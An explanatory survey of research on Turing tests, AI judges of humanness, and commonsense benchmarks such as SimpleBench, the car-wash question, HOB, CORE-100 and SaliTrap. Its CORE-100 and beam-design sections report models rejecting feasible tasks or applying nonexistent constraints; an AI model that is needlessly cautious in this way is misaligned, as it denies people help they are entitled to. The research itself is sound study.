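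The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, used a panel of expert judges. According to *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023), the organisers awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize, and the competition ended in 2020. That was before ChatGPT, so the experts' success against much weaker programs is weak evidence of how well experts would do today.

More recent evidence is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no advantage for people who said they knew a lot about language models, and the AI experts who did better in Zhang and colleagues' study were only reading transcripts. Both results provide little evidence about how well a specialist who has practised exposing chatbots would do. Such a judge would know which unusual messages tend to work and have two hours to try them.

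### AI models as judges

In an inverse or reverse Turing test, a language model is the judge. Researchers at Paris Cité University ran one for *When machines judge humanness*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* and described by Müller (2026) in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*. Seven models from early 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioned hidden witnesses. Each judge could ask up to ten questions before giving a verdict, a probability and its reasons. The witnesses were 20 members of the research group and the seven models themselves. As witnesses, the models received either a short instruction to seem human or a detailed one that asked for a consistent personality, brief answers and occasional small mistakes.

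These were the seven chatbots that, as judges, recognised a machine in only three of 98 rounds, according to Agarwal. Müller's total of 238 rounds apparently includes those with human witnesses, since seven judges questioning seven models under two sets of instructions makes 98 rounds, and questioning 20 people makes the other 140. The judges recognised the models in 6% of rounds with the short instruction and in none with the detailed one.

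Much of this failure was due to leniency, but leniency can't explain why the judges gave the machines an 88% chance of being human on average, and the real people only 78%. Part of the reason may be that the judges often asked about emotions and memories, which language models can easily describe. They also based many verdicts on whether the witness's personality and emotions seemed genuine.

Newer models do better at a simpler task. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives the judge two finished transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asks which witness was human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 78%. OpenAI's models improved from 68% for GPT-5.1 to 76% for GPT-5.5. Almost all of the newer models' errors involved machines with a persona prompt:

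| Judge | All games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, scored highest at 89%, and the persona prompt made little difference. Detectors like this measure how likely a language model is to choose each word, and they treat very predictable text as a sign of a machine. This makes them hard to fool with a made-up character, but the method only works on text from language models. GPTZero scored 59% against ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time.

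These scores do not show that AI judges could detect the latest chatbots. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they were judging, and may have been trained on text from those models. They also did not have to come up with any questions. An AI judge's explanation of its verdict may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at using the features that distinguish human from machine answers, but that both models were worse than people at identifying which features they had used.

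### Judges who know the person

A machine that can pass as a human may still fail to pass as a particular person. To test this, Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator knows both other players. One of them, the target, chats normally, while the other pretends to be the target. The interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which player is the target.

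The researchers first tried the game with ten groups of three friends, who took turns in each role. The interrogator and the target each earned $5 if the interrogator was right, and the impersonator earned $10 if not. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%, with a margin of error from 39% to 73%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Knowing someone well helps both the interrogator recognise them and the impersonator imitate them. The closest group got every round wrong, while two other close groups got every round right.

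Wellyanto then built an AI system to impersonate himself. It used an archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, 39% of them written by him, and a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most relevant to the conversation and added them to the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, then wrote the reply. The system waited at least ten seconds before answering and displayed its text at human typing speed.

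Twenty friends who had known Wellyanto for between 2 and 13 years took part. Interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with a friend imitating him. When it competed with Wellyanto himself, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the study does not show that the system beats his friends or loses to him.

Two features of the study made the system's task easier. Wellyanto had to keep up two conversations at once when he played against the system, which may have made him less like himself. The friends also didn't know that one of the players might be a machine. When asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

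The rules also limited how much the interrogators could use their shared history. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. This ruled out obvious checks of a friend's identity, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" The game therefore mainly tests whether a machine can sound like someone, rather than whether it knows what that person knows.

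Two other studies that Wellyanto and colleagues summarise suggest that friends are hard to fool. In the Individual Turing Test, people ranked possible replies by how likely each was to have come from a particular person. Current methods failed with people who knew that person but did far better with strangers. In IMPersona, judges who knew the person being imitated chatted with a single partner and decided whether it was human. The system passed as human 44% of the time, and only after it was trained further on the person's messages and given a memory system.

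Wellyanto's friends noticed that the system exaggerated his habits. It used too many emojis and wrote "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also did not object when one friend called it incompetent, although the real Wellyanto "would've pushed back". Shared history came up in spite of the rules, and one friend recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same messages but did not take up the reference.

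## Commonsense questions that models answer as well as people

An interrogator can test a witness's common sense without sharing a history with it. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that nearly everyone has and hardly anyone writes down, such as that ice melts in a hot pan and food falls off an overturned plate. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was already trying to build such knowledge into a program in 1959. He proposed that a program has common sense if it can work out for itself the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the program has to conclude that he should walk to his car and drive there.

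On the best-known written tests of this ability, the leading language models now score about as well as people.

### Winograd schemas and their successors

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If the verb is "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, because both nouns are plural. The reader has to know that officials turn down events they consider dangerous, and that people who call for violence make an event dangerous.

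Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, published this example in 1972. In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test made up of such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. He meant it as an alternative to the Turing test, which he thought rewarded bluffing. A program can't avoid a question with two possible answers by making a joke or changing the subject. Simple rules of thumb also fail. A program that always chooses the first noun scores 50%, because it gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong.

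Programs did badly at first. In a 2016 competition, the best one answered 58% of 60 questions correctly. Language models then improved so quickly that researchers needed harder tests. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by online workers. It removed problems that a simple program could solve from word patterns alone. People scored 94%, and the best model scored 79%. HellaSwag, from the same year, asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday event. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled other models. People scored about 96%, and the best model scored less than 48%. A Google model scored higher than people on WinoGrande in 2022, and GPT-4 almost matched people on HellaSwag in 2023.

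Faults in the questions make these scores hard to interpret. In one of Levesque's schemas, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can solve this using only the fact that "roof" and "repaired" often occur together, and researchers in Montreal found the same weakness in 37 of 273 schemas. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in the training data of GPT-3, a 2020 model, but the model did only slightly worse on the others. The data company Surge AI found errors in 36% of the HellaSwag questions it checked. In 2025 another group replaced HellaSwag's descriptions with meaningless filler text, and models still chose the same ending more than 65% of the time.

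Researchers still use HellaSwag. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions that leak into training data, includes HellaSwag's 10,042 questions in its evaluations.

### SimpleBench

Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, created SimpleBench in 2024 to test everyday reasoning with questions that models could not have memorised. He published ten of them and kept the rest private.

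The SimpleBench test has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI, so random guessing would score about 17%. The questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. The prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer". For most models, it also includes an instruction to think step by step.

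Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* reproduces one of the published questions, about ice cubes in a frying pan. Beth puts in four at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The options are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

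The answer is 0, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg will melt ice. The last cubes had only a minute to melt, but the question asks for whole ones. It looks like a maths problem because an average of five cubes a minute over four minutes makes 20, which means Beth must have added 11 at the start of the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the options.

Philip explains this kind of mistake in Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. In his example question, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, spins the plate upside down several times, and then counts the vegetables still on top, excluding any fruit. The answer is again 0, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose 1 or 2. Philip thinks the wording drew their attention to whether a tomato is a fruit. He argues that a language model learns to predict the next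 word rather than the next event, so it does poorly when the wording doesn't reliably indicate what would happen.

Other questions imitate famous puzzles. Weights & Biases reproduces one that resembles the riddle about one person who always lies and another who always tells the truth. In this version, the two people are sisters who both lie, so the original's elaborate solution is unnecessary. A model that recognises the riddle but misses the change may give that solution anyway.

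GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models, scored 10.7% on these questions, well below the 17% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the wrong options.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table shows how far scores have risen. The first four scores come from the November 2025 leaderboard on SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

| Model | Date of model or score | Score |
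|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | 2024 | 83.7% |

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that Fable 5 took first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 79.6%. On the 8 September leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, at 86.5%, were above the human baseline, and GPT-6 Astra was just below it at 83.6%.

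The table exaggerates the first jump, because GPT-4o was not the best model of its time. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 27.5%. Even so, o1-preview was a large improvement. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and similar training helped some other models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18.9% in its ordinary form and 30.7% in its "thinking" form. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points from thinking, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 22.8%. Longer reasoning evidently isn't enough on its own, because a model also has to account for the ice melting, and a long calculation about the number of cubes may not lead it to do that.

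Nor was every new model better than the last. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, for example, a little below GPT-5's 56.7%.

The leaderboard also shows that a model can pass a short Turing test with little common sense. GPT-4.5, which interrogators chose over real people in 73% of Jones and Bergen's games, scored 34.5% on SimpleBench. Llama 3.1 405B also passed their test but scored 23.0%, only about six points better than guessing. Interrogators who mostly made small talk were unlikely to discover this weakness.

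Philip's explanation of the early failures has not been a good prediction about language models in general. Fable 5.1 still writes by predicting text, yet it does as well as people on questions designed so that relying on the wording leads to wrong answers. Philip did allow that models could improve, and suggested that programs that check their reasoning might help. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar trick questions. Keeping the questions private stops models from memorising the answers, but models can still learn from the ten public examples that what looks like a maths problem may be about melting ice.

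### How well people do

The human baseline is much less certain than the models' scores. According to Tabbit, the nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school maths, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If the answers were independent, the plausible range for the human score would be about 79% to 89%. The real range is probably wider, because some people are better at these questions than others and nine is a small sample.

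Fable 5.1's score of 86.6% is well inside that range. Its lead of 2.9 points over the nine participants is about six questions out of 213, so we can say that the model matches these people but not that it beats them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6% was also inside the range, so models may have matched people before June 2026. Testing a hundred people on 25 questions each would reduce the margin of error to about 1.5 points either way.

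The human baseline has also changed. Philip stated on an early version of his site that English speakers could score at least 90%. In Freethink, he reported an average of 92% for a handful of people who took the whole test, and described them as more motivated and curious than average. Fable 5.1 is still about five points below their average score.

Ordinary people are the better comparison for judging whether a machine can pass for human, because they misread some trick questions when tired or in a hurry, and a machine doesn't need to avoid those mistakes to pass. A careful group is a better guide to how many of the questions people can answer when they try. According to the SimpleBench report, quoted in SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public*, the small, self-funded team could not recruit enough volunteers for statistically robust averages.

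*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* argues that earlier comparisons of language comprehension overestimated people and underestimated models. People and weaker models had trouble with the same questions, where it was reasonable to infer more than the words literally meant. Some wrong answers may therefore come from reading a question as people normally would. This could also be true of some of SimpleBench's trick questions, which would help explain why people missed about one in six.

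### From multiple choice to conversation

SimpleBench includes hints that a conversation would usually lack. The ice-cube question lists "0" as an option, which a model might otherwise miss, and the prompt asks for a realistic answer. In a chat, a model has to detect without such hints that something is physically impossible or socially odd.

Epoch AI notes that the creators wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o's 17.8% and Fable 5.1's 86.6% therefore don't measure how often either model gets everyday situations right.

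An average over five runs can also hide unreliable answers. A model could score 80% by getting the same 80% of questions right every time, or by getting each question right in four of the five runs. In conversation, the second model might unexpectedly make a mistake on any topic.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of unreliability in 18 models. Its test has 544 text and image questions, in groups of four closely related versions. The questions were chosen to be easy to explain and solve, and such that it would be surprising if a leading model failed them. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and related versions.

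Some of this drop is expected. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People would also lose points under such a rule. In addition, 73% of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam in a picture. The results are therefore weaker evidence that models' common sense is unreliable in a text conversation, but they do show that a model with a very high average can still occasionally fail easy questions.

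Finally, each SimpleBench question stands alone and contains the facts needed to answer it. In the ice-cube question, for example, the frying egg implies that the pan is hot. The car-wash question, in which someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash, leaves out the fact that the car has to be there too. In an ordinary conversation, the important fact may also be several messages away from the question. SimpleBench lists six possible answers and asks which is the most realistic, but the interrogator with her wrist in plaster offers no list of ways to spend the evening.

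## Commonsense when the deciding fact is unsaid

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, even though he needed to take the car with him.

The need to have the car there is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides the right answer. Hidden constraints are common in ordinary conversation because people rarely mention what they expect the listener to know. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models advise people in difficult circumstances, connects this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. For example, a refugee without papers may ask how to treat a burn and never mention the legal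 status that rules out the usual advice. *HEARSAYBENCH* also tried having leading models write such messages, but the models either stated the constraint outright, made it too obscure to infer, or described the situation as an outsider would.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

A few days after the Mastodon post, Wunderlich put the question to a much larger group of chatbots in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Only 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive" on the first attempt. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 15 were right sometimes, including GPT-5, which was right seven times. The other 33 were never right.

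Nearly all the wrong answers rested on the same argument, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some came close to identifying the problem. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the right answer, "drive", but for a bad reason. It argued that walking burns calories, which must be replaced with food that takes energy to produce. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but chose "walk" each time.

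People did worse than one might expect. The data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, with a button for each of the two answers, and 71.5% chose "drive". Some probably tapped a button without reading, but this is unlikely to explain every error, because 57% of the participants would have had to answer at random.

The question is therefore less useful to an interrogator than it looks. Suppose she asks it of both witnesses in a three-party Turing test, and people answer as they did for Rapidata. She picks the witness who says "walk" as the machine, and guesses when both give the same answer. She is right 86% of the time if the machine always says "walk", but only 36% of the time if it always says "drive", because then only the person ever says "walk".

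The original wording is also no longer a fair test. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models have now learned the answer from online discussion. Her colleague Chris Hay adds that the models that failed were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. Researchers need new questions to test whether models can handle hidden constraints in general.

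### A push towards driving, but not a rule

A model could treat the need for the car as decisive, or weigh it against the short walk. To tell the two apart, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and then about a coffee shop at the same distances. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance, while for coffee it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

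The researchers used seven models that anyone can download, which let them read off the probability that each model gave to each answer. They turned these probabilities into a score for each distance d:

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. A model that followed the rule "the car has to be there" would score below zero for the car wash at every distance. No model had the flat curve that such a rule would produce. Each model's car-wash scores fell as the distance grew, in much the same curve as its coffee scores but lower:

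s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift, which averaged between −2.0 and −10.1 points depending on the model. The hidden constraint shifted each model towards driving by a similar amount at every distance, but distance still affected the answer, and a short distance usually outweighed the constraint. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to the car wash from |
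|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, the constraint lowered Qwen3-8B's score by almost nine points, but the odds still favoured walking by about 150 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was the only one of the seven that chose to drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It was right because it had little preference for walking, even when the trip was for coffee, so a small effect from the constraint was enough to change its choice. Anyone who asked it only the original question would have credited it with an understanding that the other models lacked.

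A constant push can still produce good advice if it is large enough. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, four of six models chose correctly at every distance. The method also measures only a model's immediate choice, before any written reasoning, so we may learn little from it about models that think at length before they answer.

### The kinds of constraint that models miss

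Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to measure how common these mistakes are. Of its 500 questions, 142 are everyday choices in which an attractive detail, such as a short distance or a low price, favors an option that a hidden constraint rules out. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and a model judge graded the answers.

| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
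|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | Driving on a flat tyre isn't an option | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on them ranged from 29% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in the distance experiment, the strength of the misleading detail affected accuracy. The researchers wrote 19 of the scenarios in three versions, placing the car wash, for example, 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the most tempting version to 84% with the least tempting.

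### Selectivity

HOB's accuracy scores don't show why a model chose the right answer. A model that says "drive" may have worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may prefer the more cautious option. Removing the constraint separates the two explanations. If someone only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home, and a model that still says "drive" was not responding to the constraint in the first place.

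Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 question pairs. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the best answer. One edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The researchers then measured selectivity, which is how much a model's choice changes when the constraint is gone:

S = pA − pR

pA is how often the model picks the cautious option when the constraint applies, and pR is how often it picks that option after the edit has removed the constraint. Ordinary accuracy is pA alone. A model that always says "drive" has a pA of 1, so it scores 100% on ordinary accuracy. But its pR is also 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as that of a model that tosses a coin. Only a model that says "drive" when the car is needed and "walk" when it isn't can score 1.

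Five trained raters judged each version of every question. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two labelled options. The table shows results for the raters and six of the models.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
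| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on ordinary accuracy, with a perfect score, but it ranked fourth on selectivity because it was needlessly cautious in 18% of its answers to the edited questions. GPT-5.4 was needlessly cautious in 31%.

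DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is too small to be meaningful, since its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. The raters' score is also inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. A fresh group of trained raters would probably score lower. Rapidata's result suggests that people in a hurry might score much lower still, and the witness in a Turing test is more like them than like a paid rater. The best models may therefore already be as selective as the people they would have to imitate.

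Models again did poorly on presence constraints. GPT-5.4 recognised them only 47% of the time, although it was always right on the other four types. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose to drive in only 46% of answers on average. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models haven't solved the car-wash problem, but this is too harsh on some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, and two other models got 96%. All four still make mistakes by being too cautious. However, there were only 16 presence pairs, and the models may have done better because the original question is well known.

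Paired questions also need careful grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using a note on the hidden constraint in each scenario. The note described the unedited version, but GPT-5.4 applied it to the edited questions too and marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the note, it graded all 480 answers correctly.

### Models that notice the problem and carry on

CORE-100 gives the model the right answer as one of two options. In conversation, a person may ask for help with a plan that can't work, and the listener has to raise the problem unprompted. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible requests in Chinese. In one, a user has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, and asks how many trips this will take and what it will cost. The request gives the size of each load, the worker's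 walking pace and the price per trip, but the sand would run out of the funnel. Other users want to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, or to study harder to raise their score on an exam they have already taken.

To avoid the trap, a model has to identify the problem and decline to do the task. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests, and eight models did it for fewer than 30%. The requests contained an average of six irrelevant numbers, and models did worse when there were more.

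Models often noticed the trap but complied anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this for 44% of the requests, and noticed the trap and declined for only 27%. Wu and colleagues calculate that it complied 86% of the time when it noticed the trap, but they leave out the cases where it declined. With those included, the figure is about 60%. A reply that mentions the leaking funnel before calculating the number of trips is less misleading than one that only gives the calculation.

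These scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a model had failed. They tried each draft on strong models, and if it was too easy, they had another model rewrite it to hide the trap better. They also report no human baseline, and a tired person might well miss the problem in a long message full of prices and distances.

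The ranking depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100, but it avoided only 14% of SaliTrap's traps, fewer than the older DeepSeek R1 (24%). Evidently, a model can choose correctly between two options and still not object to a bad plan when nobody asks it to.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model can explain how a funnel works and still recommend carrying sand in one. Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it while working on the task. They took the requests where four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked only whether the central claim was realistic. The models then answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

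This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The experiment included only requests where the models had already identified the trap, so it is unsurprising that they could explain it when asked directly. The experiment also included no realistic claims, so a model that called every claim impossible would have scored 100%.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activity of two downloadable models whether a question contained a hidden constraint. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, but the signal it picked up was only weakly related to the answers the models preferred. The study then copied part of a model's activity from a version of each question that stated the constraint into a run where the constraint was unstated. This multiplied Qwen3-14B's odds of choosing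 the right answer by almost 600 but had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

Something in Qwen3-14B that encodes the constraint can therefore change the model's answer. The model already answered correctly about 76% of the time when the constraint was unstated, so it needed help in only a minority of cases. The classifier's accuracy is harder to interpret because the researchers collected their data before Li and colleagues had written the matched pairs in CORE-100. The two versions of each question therefore probably differed in more than the constraint, and the classifier may have detected some of those other differences in wording.

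The clearest evidence comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked models to analyse steel beams and spinning disks. Some beams carried more weight than they could bear, and some disks were spinning fast enough to burst. The models had to label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", but the prompt did not warn them that some designs were impossible. Claude Opus 5 accepted most of the impossible designs. In one reply, it stated that the load was more than the beam could bear but still marked the problem "solved".

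Yang and Wang then gave Opus 5 a new set of designs and asked only whether each load or speed was achievable. It rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 possible ones, so a general habit of saying no can't explain the rejections. When it had to give a full analysis of the same designs, it accepted some of the impossible ones. These are specialist problems, and the same may not be true of questions about car washes.

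### How fast models are improving

SaliTrap includes two pairs of successive models, released a month or two apart.

| Model | Released | Avoided the trap | Noticed but complied | Did the task without objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
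| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |

Claude gained about ten points in two months, and GPT gained about four in one month. Claude's gain is too large to be chance, but GPT's is borderline, especially since many of the requests are variations on the same scenario. In both families the newer model objected more often, but it was no less likely to notice a trap and comply anyway.

The true gains may be larger, because the test is biased against the newer models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the four models whose failures decided which requests stayed in the test, while their predecessors were not. But newer models don't always do better. On HOB's presence constraints, GPT-5.4 scored 61%, below GPT-5.2's 63%.

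Neither CORE-100 nor SaliTrap covers the models that now match people on SimpleBench, where the questions contain the facts needed to answer them. Yang and Wang tested several of these newer models in October 2026. Each model saw 38 impossible designs and 38 possible ones. Subtracting the share of possible designs that a model rejected from the share of impossible ones gives a selectivity score like the one for CORE-100:

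| Model | Impossible designs rejected | Possible designs rejected | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 of 38 | 18 of 38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |

The score rose from poor for Opus 5 to perfect for Opus 5.5. Opus 5 could already calculate the limits accurately, so the improvement was in acting on them. GPT-6 Luna rejected almost three times as many impossible designs as Opus 5, but it also rejected nearly half of the possible ones, so it was hardly better at telling the two apart.

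A model that catches an overloaded beam may still accept walking to the car wash, because an engineering problem gives it a reason to check the numbers. But missing either problem means accepting a task while overlooking the fact that makes it impossible, and the best models no longer made that mistake on these designs.

### Whether better prompts help

If models have the knowledge but fail to use it, the right instruction might fix the problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) seemed to find one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question wrongly in all 20 attempts. Telling it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result raised its score to 85%. Telling it instead that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway raised the score to only 30%, so reasoning about the goal helped more than extra facts. Under the first instruction,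 the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

In Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 used this method and answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when Jo put the same instructions inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app, the model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The app's prompt told the model to lead with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before it had reasoned. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

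Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" every time would have looked like a complete success. Wu and colleagues' test of prompts has the same problem. An instruction to check first whether a task was physically possible raised GLM-5.1's trap avoidance from 26% to 57%, but SaliTrap includes no possible tasks, so it can't be used to measure whether the model wrongly rejects them.

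Most of the benefit disappears under paired scoring. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most important thing in the question was missing, lowered the same model's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because it began to answer as if the constraint always applied.

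The same prompt can look good on one test and bad on another. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of HOB questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed its answers when the constraint applied and made it more cautious when the constraint didn't apply, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. The tests use different pairs, formats and grading, so it isn't certain why their results disagree.

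Weaker models do better when the question states the missing fact. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% on questions where the constraint applied. People seldom add such a clause because they expect the listener to know how heavy a couch is.

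## Requests that unfold over several messages

People also leave details out of a request because they haven't thought of them yet, and add them later. Someone might ask a friend to suggest a dinner menu, then mention that eight people are coming, and then that two of them are vegetarian. The friend has to revise the menu each time to fit everything said so far. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) that language models are much worse at this than at handling the same request in a single message.

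### Cutting a request into shards

Laban and colleagues started with about 600 requests from existing benchmarks, covering six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands that operate other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They split each request into shards, short messages that each add one piece of information. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. The sharded version begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later messages.

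Each model received the requests in three ways:

- In the full condition, the original request arrives in one message.
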